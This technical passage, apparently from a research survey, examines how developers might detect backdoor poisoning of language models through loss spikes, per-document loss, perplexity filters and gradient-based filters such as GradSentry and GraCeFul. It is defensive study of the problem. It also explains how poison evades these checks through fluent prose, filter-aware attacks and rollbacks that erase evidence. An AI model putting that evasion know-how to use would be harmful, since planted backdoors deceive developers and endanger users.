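Even in a run known to be poisoned, 96% of spikes fall on clean steps. In the last row, the poison would add about 250 spikes to the usual 21, so the developer could detect it by counting spikes. With the original assumptions, the poison adds less than one spike, which nobody could notice given that the models in the *K2-Horizon* comparison had anywhere from 30 to 403 spikes.

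An insider could pack so much poison into one batch that it is certain to cause a spike. If that happens in one run in 100, the chance that a particular spike came from the packed batch is about 0.05%. But the attacked run has only about 22 spikes to check, and a batch full of gibberish is easy to recognise.

A spike's size can also make poison an unlikely cause. During one brief spike, the loss of the largest *K2-Horizon* model rose from 0.89 to 1.07. Each batch held 33.6 million tokens, so for poison to raise the average loss that much, a single batch would have to contain over 300 of the gibberish documents used by Souly and colleagues, more than their whole attack needed. Scattered poison could contribute to such a spike only by further destabilizing a model that was already unstable.

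### What clipping, skipping and rollbacks do to the evidence

The automatic remedies developers use to keep training stable can remove the signs a monitor would look for. Gradient clipping, for example, makes an unusual batch less likely to disturb later steps. It doesn't change the batch's own loss, which the software computes before the update, and the model still learns from any poison in the batch.

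The adaptive clipping in *ZClip* eliminated loss spikes in all but the most extreme settings tested. *AdaGC* sets a separate adaptive limit for each block of parameters and reports spike scores of zero for three models with up to 10 billion parameters. A monitor on such a run should record each gradient norm before clipping and how strongly it was clipped, because the loss curve may not show a spike.

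Skipping a poisoned batch removes its influence, so that part of the attack fails. But skipping batches doesn't necessarily make training stable. When Chen and colleagues skipped batches with unusually high losses and restored an earlier optimizer state, new spikes soon followed. Masking the 0.2% of tokens with the highest losses removed the major spikes but left the model with a worse loss.

Training systems handle skipped data differently. The one described in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) skips the update when it detects a spike, then puts the same data back into randomly chosen later batches. If the data were poisoned, the model would still train on them, but with fewer poisoned sequences in each batch. An investigator would need a record of which batches each sequence went into.

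Rollbacks remove evidence from the final loss curve. In the first phase of the largest *K2-Horizon* run, 69% of spike episodes were on abandoned branches, so anyone who received only the final history would miss them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) automates rollbacks. When a spike occurs, the system goes back a short way and temporarily changes how it routes tokens through the model, which saves the run without anyone having to look at the data.

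### What a spike is still good for

The duration of a spike is a clue to its cause. Unusual text raises the loss or gradient norm on the step that contains it, while instability can keep them high for much longer. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), gradient clipping took effect on only 0.16% of steps after the initial warm-up, always for a single step at a time. The report describes this as consistent with odd batches, such as ones with few distinct tokens, rather than with instability.

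Monitors built to protect a run often ignore brief loss spikes. The *K2-Horizon* monitor restarts training only if the loss stays high for ten consecutive steps and exceeds a second, higher threshold at least once. That makes sense for saving computing time, but a search for bad data should also keep single-step spikes.

The resulting list can be very short. *OPEN-1B* skipped five updates whenever the gradient norm exceeded 5, and only two batches in the whole run triggered the rule. Each contained several million tokens, too many to read in full. A reviewer would have to sort the sequences first, for example by loss or repetitiveness, and read the most unusual ones.

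Losses recorded during a spike are a poor guide for this sorting. At the peak of one spike, Chen and colleagues found the model's worst prediction on held-out text in an ordinary phrase about a commemoration. The correct ending of the word "Commandery" had a loss of 610 nats, and replacing the preceding token with a comma reduced it to 12.7. It's safer to recompute the losses with a checkpoint from well before the spike and look more closely at text that is still hard to predict.

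Measuring the model's loss on clean held-out data after a spike can't show whether poison caused it. *BioMatrix* (2026) compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike and found no meaningful change in held-out loss. Its developers think unusual batches in their mixture of text and biological data most likely triggered the spikes. The comparison suggests the spikes did no general damage, but a backdoor would also leave held-out loss almost unchanged.

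Reading the batches can reveal faults in the data pipeline. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to sequences with very little variety, such as a single token repeated throughout. The loss also dipped 16 times in each phase of training. Each phase used 16 data files, with duplicate documents at roughly the same position in every file. A monitor that looks only for rises would miss these dips, and would also miss an insider who packed many copies of one document together once the model had learned to predict it.

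The same checks could catch crude sabotage, such as a data file replaced with junk. If the junk continued for thousands of steps, the loss would probably move to a new level instead of spiking. Planned changes can look similar. The loss in *Mellum2* shifted visibly when the developers changed the data mixture. Another of its curves dropped after they moved to a different computing cluster, because of how the software calculated the plotted value. Investigators therefore need a record of changes to software and hardware as well as data.

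## Can the loss of each single document give the poison away?

The loss of a single document can reveal crude poison, such as long stretches of gibberish, because it isn't averaged with the rest of the batch. But it doesn't reliably separate poison from clean text. Some defences discard high-loss examples and others discard low-loss ones, and each approach has worked in some experiments and failed in others. Poison is often hard for the model to predict before training on it and easy afterwards, so the result depends on when the developer measures the loss.

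Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning and from image classifiers. In both cases the model trains for several epochs (passes through the whole training set), whereas in pretraining it sees most documents only once.

### Discarding examples with high loss

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, tried the high-loss rule on a 3-billion-parameter model that was learning to follow written instructions. Its training set had about 5,000 examples, mostly questions about whether a text was positive or toxic. In 100 of these examples, a negative text contained the trigger phrase "James Bond" but had a positive label. After ten epochs, the model misjudged 92.8% of new negative texts that contained the phrase.

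The team expected the poisoned examples to have a high loss because their labels contradict the rest of the data. They trained the model for two epochs, computed the loss of every example and discarded those with the highest loss. Discarding 6.3% of the training set removed half the poisoned examples. A model retrained on the remainder misclassified 35.2% of the triggered texts, and its validation accuracy fell by 3.0%.

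The rule worked much less well with losses from other checkpoints.

| Model that computed the losses | Share of the data to discard to remove half the poison |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 22.4% |
| After two epochs | 6.3% |
| After six epochs | 53.2% |

After six epochs, deleting the highest-loss examples first worked slightly worse than deleting examples at random, which would remove half the poison once half the data were gone. By then the model had learned the wrong labels, so the poison had a low loss. Before fine-tuning, nearly every example had a high loss. A developer can't pick the best checkpoint for this method without already knowing which examples are poisoned.

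Looking for poisoned examples by their high loss can fail after only two epochs. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, fine-tuned models on three tasks, with 2% to 10% of the examples poisoned, and scored the examples by loss after two epochs. They report the chance that a random poisoned example has a higher loss than a random clean one, which would be 0.5 if loss did not help tell them apart. It was 0.029 for one task and 0.000 for the other two, so in those two practically every poisoned example had a lower loss than every clean one.

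The poison rate can't be the whole explanation, because it was about 2% both in Wan and colleagues' experiment and in one of these three tasks. The models, tasks and training settings also differed. Wu and colleagues suggest that filtering in the opposite direction may help, and it would have worked almost perfectly on their data.

It worked less well in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), which tested both rules on direct preference optimization with 5% of the preference data poisoned. The paper compared three ways an attacker might choose which examples to alter. Discarding the 10% of examples with the highest loss missed most of the poison in all three cases. Discarding low-loss examples caught 60% of the poison in one case but failed in the other two.

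### Discarding examples that the model learns too fast

The low-loss rule comes from research on image classifiers. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with each of nine attacks in turn. In every case the average loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones, because a trigger that always goes with the same class is easier to recognise than an ordinary object. For six attacks, the average loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. It generally fell fastest for the attacks with the highest success rates.

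Simply discarding low-loss images early in training didn't work. Some poisoned images still had a high loss, and several attacks needed only 50 or 100 examples to succeed. If the researchers waited longer, many clean images had a low loss too. Their method therefore widens the gap before it separates the images:

1. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, the training code tries to hold each image's loss $\ell$ near a threshold $\gamma$, set at 0.5. It does so by minimising $\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot\ell$ instead of $\ell$. Above the threshold this is ordinary training, and below it the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. Clean images hover around the threshold, while many poisoned ones drop through it.
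2. The code then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss as probable poison.
3. For the remaining 80 epochs, it trains normally on the other 99% and maximises the loss on the 1%. This breaks the link between the trigger and its class, so the method can disarm a backdoor without finding every poisoned image.

Averaged over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from 97.73% to 7.69%, and accuracy on clean images rose slightly. The third step relies on the backdoor having one target class, but a language-model backdoor can instead produce gibberish or a command. Raising the loss on 1% of a web collection would also make the model worse at predicting a lot of harmless text.

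### Comparing whole loss curves

Models sometimes learn poison more slowly than clean data. This happened in the experiment by Wan and colleagues, where stopping after two epochs kept the attack's success at 21.4%. *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) found both faster and slower learning of poison in image classifiers. The poisoned images of one attack had a higher loss than clean ones until epoch 10 and a lower loss afterwards. The paper's defence, BaDLoss, therefore looks for any unusual loss curve.

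It needs 250 images that people have verified as clean. The developer puts these into the training set, trains for 30% of the planned epochs and records the loss of every image after each one. The losses of image $i$ form a vector $s_i$, its trajectory. The method finds the 50 verified images with the nearest trajectories and computes

$$\text{score}(i)=\sum_{g\,\in\,\text{50 nearest}}\ln\left(\lVert s_i-g\rVert+\epsilon\right)$$

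where $g$ is the trajectory of a verified image and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The developer discards the 40% of images with the highest scores and trains a new model from scratch on the rest.

Alex and colleagues used seven attacks, whose triggers included a small patch, a single pixel, blended noise and faint stripes. They planted several at once because a dataset collected from the web may have more than one attacker. The table gives average attack success rates in that setting.

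| Dataset | Other defences | BaDLoss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 63.44% | 7.98% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 74.83% | 10.29% |
| Imagenette (larger photographs) | 41.74% | 19.17% |

On ImageNet-1k, which has 1.2 million images, BaDLoss reduced the average attack success rate from 88.57% without a defence to 15.61%. On CIFAR-10, with one attack at a time, it reduced the rate from 79.20% to 4.02%, while Anti-Backdoor Learning left it at 81.34%. Anti-Backdoor Learning did much better in its original paper, which suggests that how quickly a model learns poisoned examples depends on the details of the attack and the training.

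BaDLoss discards a lot of good data. About 3,400 of the ImageNet images (0.28%) carried poison, but the method rejected 480,000. Even if it caught all the poison, more than 99% of the rejected images were clean. In the single-attack tests on CIFAR-10, average accuracy on clean images fell from 91.89% to 85.05%. Alex and colleagues say that the developer can discard less data when less poison is likely. They tested only image classifiers and say language models are beyond the paper's scope.

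### Documents that the model sees only once

A document that appears once in pretraining gives the developer a single loss value instead of a curve. The training code computes this loss just before the update that uses the document, so it has one advantage over the scores in fine-tuning: the model can't yet have memorised the document.

The model may already have learned the backdoor from earlier poisoned documents. With the English-to-German backdoor of Souly and colleagues, the change of language causes a high loss at first, but once the model has learned to predict it, later poisoned documents have an ordinary loss. Gibberish keeps a high loss throughout the run.

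A developer can approximate each document's loss curve by recomputing its loss at several saved checkpoints. An early checkpoint is useful because it has trained on little of the poison. If an attacker scatters 250 documents at random, a checkpoint from 20% of the way through training has trained on about 50 of them, and Souly and colleagues found that even 100 were too few for the gibberish backdoor. A document whose loss is high at that checkpoint and much lower at the end is worth inspecting. But loss also falls this way on clean text about any subject the model learned in between, such as a rarely used programming language.

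A reference model trained only on trusted text avoids contamination, and it can score documents before the main run begins. Computing a loss without updating the model takes about a third as much computation as a full training step. Scoring the whole collection with a model as large as the final one would therefore take about a third of the main run's computation, while a model a hundredth of the size would take about 0.3%.

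For pretraining, the most useful part of BaDLoss may be its comparison with verified clean examples. 250 examples would be far too few to represent every language and format on the web, but a developer could collect trusted samples of many kinds of text and compare a forum post in Finnish with other forum posts in Finnish instead of with the average document. None of the teams above tested this, or the use of saved checkpoints, in pretraining.

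### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter applies the high-loss rule with a separate language model, usually before training. Perplexity and average loss rank documents identically if the same model computes them. The filter relies on poison reading badly, which it often doesn't.

- *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) reports an average perplexity of 7.8 for fluent poisoned answers and 14.1 for clean ones, so a filter would discard the clean answers first.
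- *Thought-Transfer* (2026) compared 100 poisoned and 100 clean examples of step-by-step reasoning. A threshold that caught 15% of the poison also discarded 18% of the clean examples.
- Wu and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to score the inputs of their three tasks. The median perplexity of the poison was lower in all three. A filter that discarded up to 5% of clean inputs caught 2.8% of the poison in one task and none in the others.

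Averaging the loss also hides poison inside a long document. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token document each have a loss 10 nats higher than usual, the average rises by only 0.1 nats. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) therefore averages perplexity over a short sliding window and flags abrupt shifts. In its simplest test, this method classified 86.8% of samples correctly, with a false alarm rate of about 10%, but it caught much less of the poison when the attack also concealed it. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) splits a text in two and compares the perplexity of the halves. This method is meant for systems that look up documents while answering, where there are few texts to check.

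A short window also picks up every surprising phrase in clean text. A billion documents of 1,000 tokens each contain 100 billion non-overlapping ten-token windows, and many of these contain telephone numbers, part numbers or names that no model could predict.

Some clean documents are as hard to predict as gibberish throughout. Software sites publish lists of hashes, which are codes for checking that a file has arrived intact. A common type has 64 characters, each of which can be any of 16 digits and letters with nearly equal probability. The lowest possible average loss on a new hash is $\ln 16 \approx 2.8$ nats per character, or 5.5 nats per token if a token covers two characters. This is close to the lower estimate for a whole gibberish document in the earlier worked example. Tables of measurements are also hard to predict, though less so.

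Text in a rare language can also have a high loss because the model has seen little of it, and discarding that text would keep the model from ever improving at that language. Alex and colleagues warn that BaDLoss may similarly flag images from small classes more often, because the model learns them less steadily. They suggest including a minimum number of verified examples from every class.

Developers already discard much of this text for other reasons. The Dolma 3 filters that Graf and colleagues studied remove pages with too many symbols or too much repetition, then pages that don't appear to be in English, and then pages that a classifier rates as low quality. Of the pages with inserted poison, 28.8% passed the first filter, 40.4% of those passed the English filter, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality filter. Overall, 5.5% passed all three, close to the 7.2% for pages with their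 original comments. The filters removed most pages of both kinds but barely distinguished between them. A developer who wants a multilingual model, or one that reads data files, can't filter so strictly.

### What the false alarms cost

In a collection of a billion documents, even a filter that wrongly flags only one clean document in 10,000 produces 100,000 false alarms.

Published filters have far higher false alarm rates. The next table compares two of them with that hypothetical filter, assuming 250 of the billion documents are poisoned. The original tests used small datasets and other kinds of poison, so the figures are only illustrative.

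| Filter | Poison caught | False alarm rate | Poisoned documents found | Clean documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical filter | 100% | 0.01% | 250 | 100,000 |
| High loss after two epochs (Wan and colleagues) | 50% | about 5% | 125 | about 50 million |
| Perplexity (*Thought-Transfer*) | 15% | 18% | 38 | 180 million |

How much the false alarms matter depends on what the developer does with the flagged documents. One person could read 100,000 of them in about ten months at one minute each, which a large company could afford. Deleting them unread would remove only 0.01% of the collection, although the deleted documents would mainly be unusual kinds of text. If 50 million documents were flagged, there would be too many to read, and deleting them would remove 5% of the data.

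A filter can also be useful without catching all the poison. Removing 60% of 250 gibberish documents would leave 100, and the attack of Souly and colleagues failed with that number. The attacker can respond by publishing more. If a filter catches a share $p$ of the poison, the attacker needs $250/(1-p)$ documents for 250 to remain, which is 625 at 60% and 25,000 at 99%. That makes an outsider's attack more expensive and easier to notice, unless the attacker can write documents that get past the filter.

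### Attackers who plan for the filter

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied attackers who know which filter the defender uses. They tested five filters, including one that trains a model on all the data and discards the examples with the highest loss. Their own attacks got past the filters, while none of the earlier attacks they tried did. With 3% poison, their attacks raised error from 3% to 24% on a spam classifier and from 12% to 29% on a film-review classifier.

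The loss filter failed because it computed losses with a model that had trained on the poison. An attacker who can change the model enough also changes which examples have a high loss, so the poison can end up with a low one. Poisoned examples can similarly help one another evade other filters. For example, a search for isolated points misses a poisoned example that has several others near it.

These attackers had large advantages, since they knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, and the models were linear classifiers, which are much simpler than language models. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker may know less, but argue that a defence should hold even against one who knows this much. They also considered only automatic filters, and say some of the poison could still look odd to a human expert.

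Using a reference model trained on trusted text addresses part of the criticism, because the poison can't influence that model. This approach doesn't help against fluent poison. Graf and colleagues assume attackers can run publicly released filters on their own text before posting it, so a developer has good reason to keep the scoring model and threshold private.

Alex and colleagues accept that an informed attacker could make poison whose loss curves resemble those of clean examples, but argue that this would take several rounds of complex training and might be impractical. This defence is weaker in pretraining, where an attacker has to imitate only a single loss value instead of a curve, and can do so just by writing well. In Hu and colleagues' agent experiments, the most effective poison was ordinary technical prose.

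### Backdoors that look like ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, object more generally that a defender who assumes nothing about the data or the attack can't distinguish a backdoor from a natural pattern. In one experiment, they pasted hats onto training pictures of cats. The pictures looked plausible and their labels were correct, but the trained model tended to classify other things in hats as cats. They also found a trigger that nobody had planted. In a model trained on the unaltered ImageNet photographs, adding a tennis ball to a picture could change the prediction to "tennis ball".

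Language models also learn harmless patterns of this kind. The opening words of a common software licence make a model continue with the rest of the licence, because thousands of documents continue that way. A backdoor also reliably pairs a phrase with a fixed continuation in the data, and the loss on either pattern falls as the model learns it. A low-loss rule would therefore flag licences, cookie notices and often-quoted verses along with any poison.

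Every defence therefore relies on an assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues propose one of their own, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on unseen examples with feature $\phi$, such as its confidence in their labels, after training on $k$ examples with that feature. The strength of the feature is

$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

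or how much one more example changes the output. If some natural feature were stronger than the planted trigger, it would make a better trigger itself, and a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one. They prove that their method finds the poison when the assumption holds, and it worked on a range of standard image attacks.

To illustrate the definition, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small models on random halves of one poisoned dataset. Their practical method uses an approximation, but repeating a large pretraining run even a few times would be too expensive. Alex and colleagues also dispute the assumption, because models learned some of their attacks more slowly than clean images.

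The argument doesn't rule out detection when the developer can specify in advance which behaviours are unacceptable. For example, no developer wants a phrase that makes the model write gibberish or run an unknown command, whether or not somebody planted it. But a document's loss contains no information about whether the behaviour it teaches is harmful.

### When the behaviour isn't in the data

Reading the flagged documents may not reveal the poison either. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models to give a secret response to a secret prompt, though neither appeared in the training data. They propose this as a way for dataset owners to show that someone has trained a model on their data. They pretrained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, and poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough. Benchmark scores did not change significantly.

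A developer who searched that dataset for the prompt or the response would find neither, and a reviewer reading a poisoned document couldn't tell what it teaches. A filter that only checks whether text is unusual avoids this problem. The poisoned texts were jumbles of unrelated words, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated all of them low quality.

Bouaziz and colleagues say that a perplexity filter would also remove the poison easily, but their figures don't establish this. They report an average perplexity of 8.6 for the poison and none for clean text. A perplexity of 8.6 corresponds to a loss of about 2.2 nats per token, which is normal for ordinary prose. Because the poison is garbled text, 8.6 is more plausible as a loss in nats than as a perplexity. If it is a loss, the filter would work well. The researchers did not try to disguise the poison, and they warn that further development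 could make it harder to spot.

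## Can the gradient of each single document give it away?

In small fine-tuning datasets, filters that examine each example's gradient have found almost all the poison. They haven't been shown to work in pretraining, where poisoned documents are thousands of times rarer and clean text is far more varied. Another approach limits how much any one sequence can change the model, without trying to find the poison. It guarantees useful protection against only a handful of poisoned sequences, and it makes the model perform worse.

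### Poisoned examples with larger gradients

In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020), Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared the average gradients that poisoned and clean pictures of clothes produced in small image classifiers. In one experiment, they blended pictures of coats into pictures of dresses and kept the label "dress". The poisoned pictures had larger gradients than the clean ones, and the two averages pointed in partly opposite directions.

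In another experiment, they planted a backdoor by adding a white square to 1% of the pictures and labelling them as coats. The gradients from the poisoned pictures were much larger at first, but the difference faded as the model learned the trigger. A gradient filter therefore has the same timing problem as the loss-based filters in the previous section.

These were averages over pictures that the researchers knew to be poisoned, so they don't show how well a monitor could pick out a single one. Hong and colleagues wanted a defence that didn't depend on finding the poison. They used a training method from privacy research, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which shortens any example's gradient that is longer than a cap $C$ and then adds random noise to the sum:

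$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + \text{noise}\right), \qquad \text{noise} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2C^2I)$$

Ordinary clipping shortens only the averaged gradient. In the four-sequence batch from the first section, the average was (0.75, 1.0), and ordinary clipping at 1.0 turned it into (0.6, 0.8). Clipping each sequence at 1.0 before averaging instead gives about (0.70, 0.25). This cuts the second component, which came entirely from the odd sequence, to a quarter of its original size and hardly changes the first.

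Clipping worked well against a single poisoned record. In a model that classified shopping records, one poisoned record made the model misclassify a chosen target in 47% of attempts, and clipping reduced that to 9%. When the attacker could add several records, the success rate stayed above 94% despite clipping, although the attacker needed about five records on average instead of about one. Each clipped gradient is small, but several that point the same way still add up. Adding enough noise reduced the success rate to 7%, but the model lost about three quarters of its accuracy.

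### Why direction can show what length hides

A gradient's length doesn't show which parameters a document would change, but its direction does. A common measure of direction is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Suppose a model has two parameters, and ordinary text mostly changes the first.

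| Document | Gradient | Length | Cosine with the first axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| News article | (2.0, 0.2) | 2.01 | 0.995 |
| Recipe | (1.0, −0.1) | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| Server log | (5.0, 0.5) | 5.02 | 0.995 |
| Poisoned document | (0.2, 2.0) | 2.01 | 0.10 |

A monitor that measured only gradient length would flag the harmless server log and miss the poisoned document, whose gradient is the same length as the news article's. The cosine distinguishes these documents.

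In real models with billions of parameters, even an ordinary document's gradient is nearly perpendicular to the average. If the gradient noise scale equals a batch of 2,048 sequences, as in the middle row of the earlier table, the typical cosine between one sequence's gradient and the true gradient is about $1/\sqrt{2049}$, or 0.02, so a poisoned document with a cosine of zero wouldn't stand out. A useful filter has to detect a more specific pattern than distance from the average.

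### GradSentry

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, look at how each example's gradient is spread over different directions. They treat the gradient as a matrix and use only the model's output layer, which converts the model's internal state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. For one training example, the gradient of that layer is

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - e_{y_t})\,h_t^{\top}$$

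Here $p_t$ is the vector of predicted probabilities at position $t$, $e_{y_t}$ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere, and $h_t$ is the internal state. Each token contributes one simple pattern, a column multiplied by a row. Singular value decomposition rewrites any matrix as a sum of such patterns that are all perpendicular to one another. The strengths of the patterns are the singular values, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$

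To save time, GradSentry keeps only the first eighth of the matrix's rows and columns and estimates the 16 largest singular values. It converts them into shares and computes their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_{l=1}^{16}\sigma_l}, \qquad \bar H = -\frac{1}{\ln 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \ln p_j$$

The score $\bar H$ is near 0 if one pattern dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. For example, with four singular values and $\ln 4$ in place of $\ln 16$, (10, 1, 1, 1) would score 0.57 and (4, 3, 3, 3) would score 0.99. Doubling the gradient leaves the score unchanged, so the score contains information that the gradient norm doesn't.

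The filter discards examples whose scores are above a threshold. It fits a smooth curve to the distribution of scores and puts the threshold at the lowest point between the peak nearest 0 and the peak nearest 1. If there aren't two clear peaks, the threshold is 0.7.

Zhao and colleagues tested the filter on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets. Each dataset had between 3,401 and 5,000 training examples, 10% of which were poisoned. In every attack, the poisoned answer ended with an invitation to click a malicious link.

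| Trigger | Attack success without a filter | Share of flagged WebQA examples that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens (BadNets) | 85–99% | 56% |
| A fixed sentence (AddSent) | 50–99% | 58% |
| Words in several parts of the prompt (CBA) | 91–96% | 54% |
| Text rewritten in the style of the Bible (StyleBkd) | 99–100% | 55% |

GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of attack and dataset, and the attack success rate fell to zero. On WebQA, nearly half of the examples it discarded were clean. On the other three datasets, about 95% or more of the discarded examples were poisoned.

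The filter also found every poisoned example at every poison rate tested, from 1% to 90% of the examples. Zhao and colleagues then tested it against an attacker who knew how it worked and added ordinary sentences to the prompt and more of the correct answer to the response. The filter still found every poisoned example, but the attacker had kept the same trigger and malicious ending.

Their explanation is that the model has to learn two things from a poisoned example, the normal task and the link between trigger and response, which spreads the example's gradient over more directions. Answer length may also explain part of the result. A matrix built from $n$ tokens has at most $n$ nonzero singular values, so its score can't exceed $\ln n/\ln 16$ when $n$ is below 16. If the loss covers only the answer, as is common in fine-tuning, an answer shorter than eight tokens can't score above 0.75.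 The best threshold for FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions, was about 0.76. Trivia answers are often a name or a date, and the malicious ending makes the poisoned ones longer. In pretraining, the loss covers every token of documents that are mostly hundreds of tokens long, so this effect of length would disappear.

Zhao and colleagues write that using the filter in pretraining needs further investigation. One difficulty is choosing the threshold. If 250 of a billion documents were poisoned, the poison rate would be 40,000 times lower than the lowest they tested, and there would be too few poisoned documents to form a visible peak. A fixed threshold wouldn't work well either, because the best value ranged from about 0.70 to 0.80 depending on the model.

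The filter also raises false alarms. With no poison in the data, it wrongly flagged an average of 2.8% of examples across the four datasets, ranging from 0.06% on two of them to 10.6% on WebQA. Even the lowest rate would flag 600,000 clean documents in a billion, and the average rate would flag 28 million. Web text is also more varied than any of the four datasets.

### Grouping similar gradients

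Poisoned examples that teach the same behaviour should have gradients that resemble one another. GraCeFul, the filter that Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, relies on this similarity. It works in four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the output layer for each example.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the matrix as a mixture of slow and fast waves, and keep only the slowest 1/64 of them.
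3. Reduce the result to 32 numbers per example.
4. Split the examples into two clusters by cosine similarity and discard the smaller one.

On four question-answering datasets with 10% poison, GraCeFul detected 87% to 100% of the poisoned examples and flagged almost no clean ones. The attack success rate fell to zero in all 12 tests, even where some poison remained. But when Wu, Cheng and colleagues used gradients from the first attention layer instead, the attacks still succeeded 60% to 99% of the time.

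The last step assumes that there is poison to remove and that it forms the smaller cluster. When Zhao and colleagues ran GraCeFul on clean datasets, it discarded 21% of the examples on average and 48% of WebQA. In a web collection, the two clusters might be code and prose, or English and other languages. A billion documents would also require about $5\times10^{17}$ pairwise comparisons.

### Tracing bad behaviour back to the data

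A developer who already has examples of an unwanted behaviour can search for training documents with similar gradients. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested this on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

They took two models that other researchers had fine-tuned in this way, one Qwen and one Mistral. They asked each model questions unrelated to programming and kept the answers that were clearly harmful. Then they computed gradients for those answers and for 12,000 code examples, half insecure and half closely matched but secure. They scored each code example by the average similarity between its gradient and those of the harmful answers.

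A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one with probability 0.604 for Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral, where 0.5 would mean no relationship. This shows that gradients can link training data to behaviour that looks completely different. The team computed these gradients after the models had learned the bad behaviour, so the result supports using gradients to investigate a trained model more strongly than it supports using them to screen data before training.

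A score of 0.865 is also far too low to find a few poisoned documents in a web collection. If the score were the same for separating poisoned documents from clean ones, then on average 135 million out of a billion clean documents would rank above each poisoned one.

Storing full gradients would take too much space, so the method compresses them. It uses random projections to reduce each selected layer's gradient to a 32-by-32 matrix, then keeps only the strongest pattern in that matrix, a column $u$ and a row $v$. This takes 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. Two documents $a$ and $b$ then have the similarity

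$$s(a,b) = \sum_{\text{layers } \ell} \left(u_\ell(a)\cdot u_\ell(b)\right)\left(v_\ell(a)\cdot v_\ell(b)\right)$$

The team used the method to clean Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples. They discarded the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of a large set of unsafe responses, then fine-tuned three small models on the rest. They tested the models' safety with an attack that searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request.

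| Model | Attack success, full dataset | After filtering by a language model | After filtering by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The language model removed the same share of the data, judging each example by how safe its text looked. That hardly helped, which suggests that the gradients contained information that wasn't apparent from the text. Scores on ability tests mostly stayed close to those of models trained on the full dataset.

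Nobody had planted the harmful examples in either experiment, and discarding a fifth of a dataset is very different from finding 250 documents. The method also needs examples of the behaviour, so it could miss a backdoor whose effect the developer didn't expect. Reddy and colleagues suggest combining their method with existing poison detectors, both before training and in investigations afterwards.

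### Why separate gradients are expensive

Training code does not normally compute the gradient of a single document. For one layer and one sequence, let $x_t$ be the layer's input at token $t$ and $\delta_t$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The sequence's gradient for that layer is $\sum_t \delta_t x_t^\top$. Training code usually sums these products over every token of every sequence in one large matrix multiplication, the operation graphics processors do fastest.

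According to *ZEMA* (2026), an algorithm that needs separate gradients has to stop the matrix multiplication at the end of each example, and a straightforward implementation writes a full gradient matrix to memory each time. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a single gradient takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so a batch of 2,048 sequences would need about 29 terabytes. Processors also normally share only their summed gradients, which don't preserve the differences between examples.

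A developer who only wants the lengths can avoid most of this. Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, described how to compute them without forming the gradients. If each example has a single input vector $x$, its gradient is $\delta x^\top$ and its squared length is simply $\lVert\delta\rVert^2\lVert x\rVert^2$. For a sequence of $T$ tokens, the formula becomes

$$\lVert g\rVert^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{u=1}^{T} (x_t\cdot x_u)(\delta_t\cdot\delta_u)$$

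The double sum needs a value for every pair of tokens, so its computation and memory grow with the square of the sequence length $T$. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* notes that it saves memory traffic only when $2T^2$ is smaller than the number of weights in the layer. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so the double sum saves memory traffic at 2,048 tokens, where $2T^2$ is 8.4 million, but not at 4,096, where it is 33.6 million.

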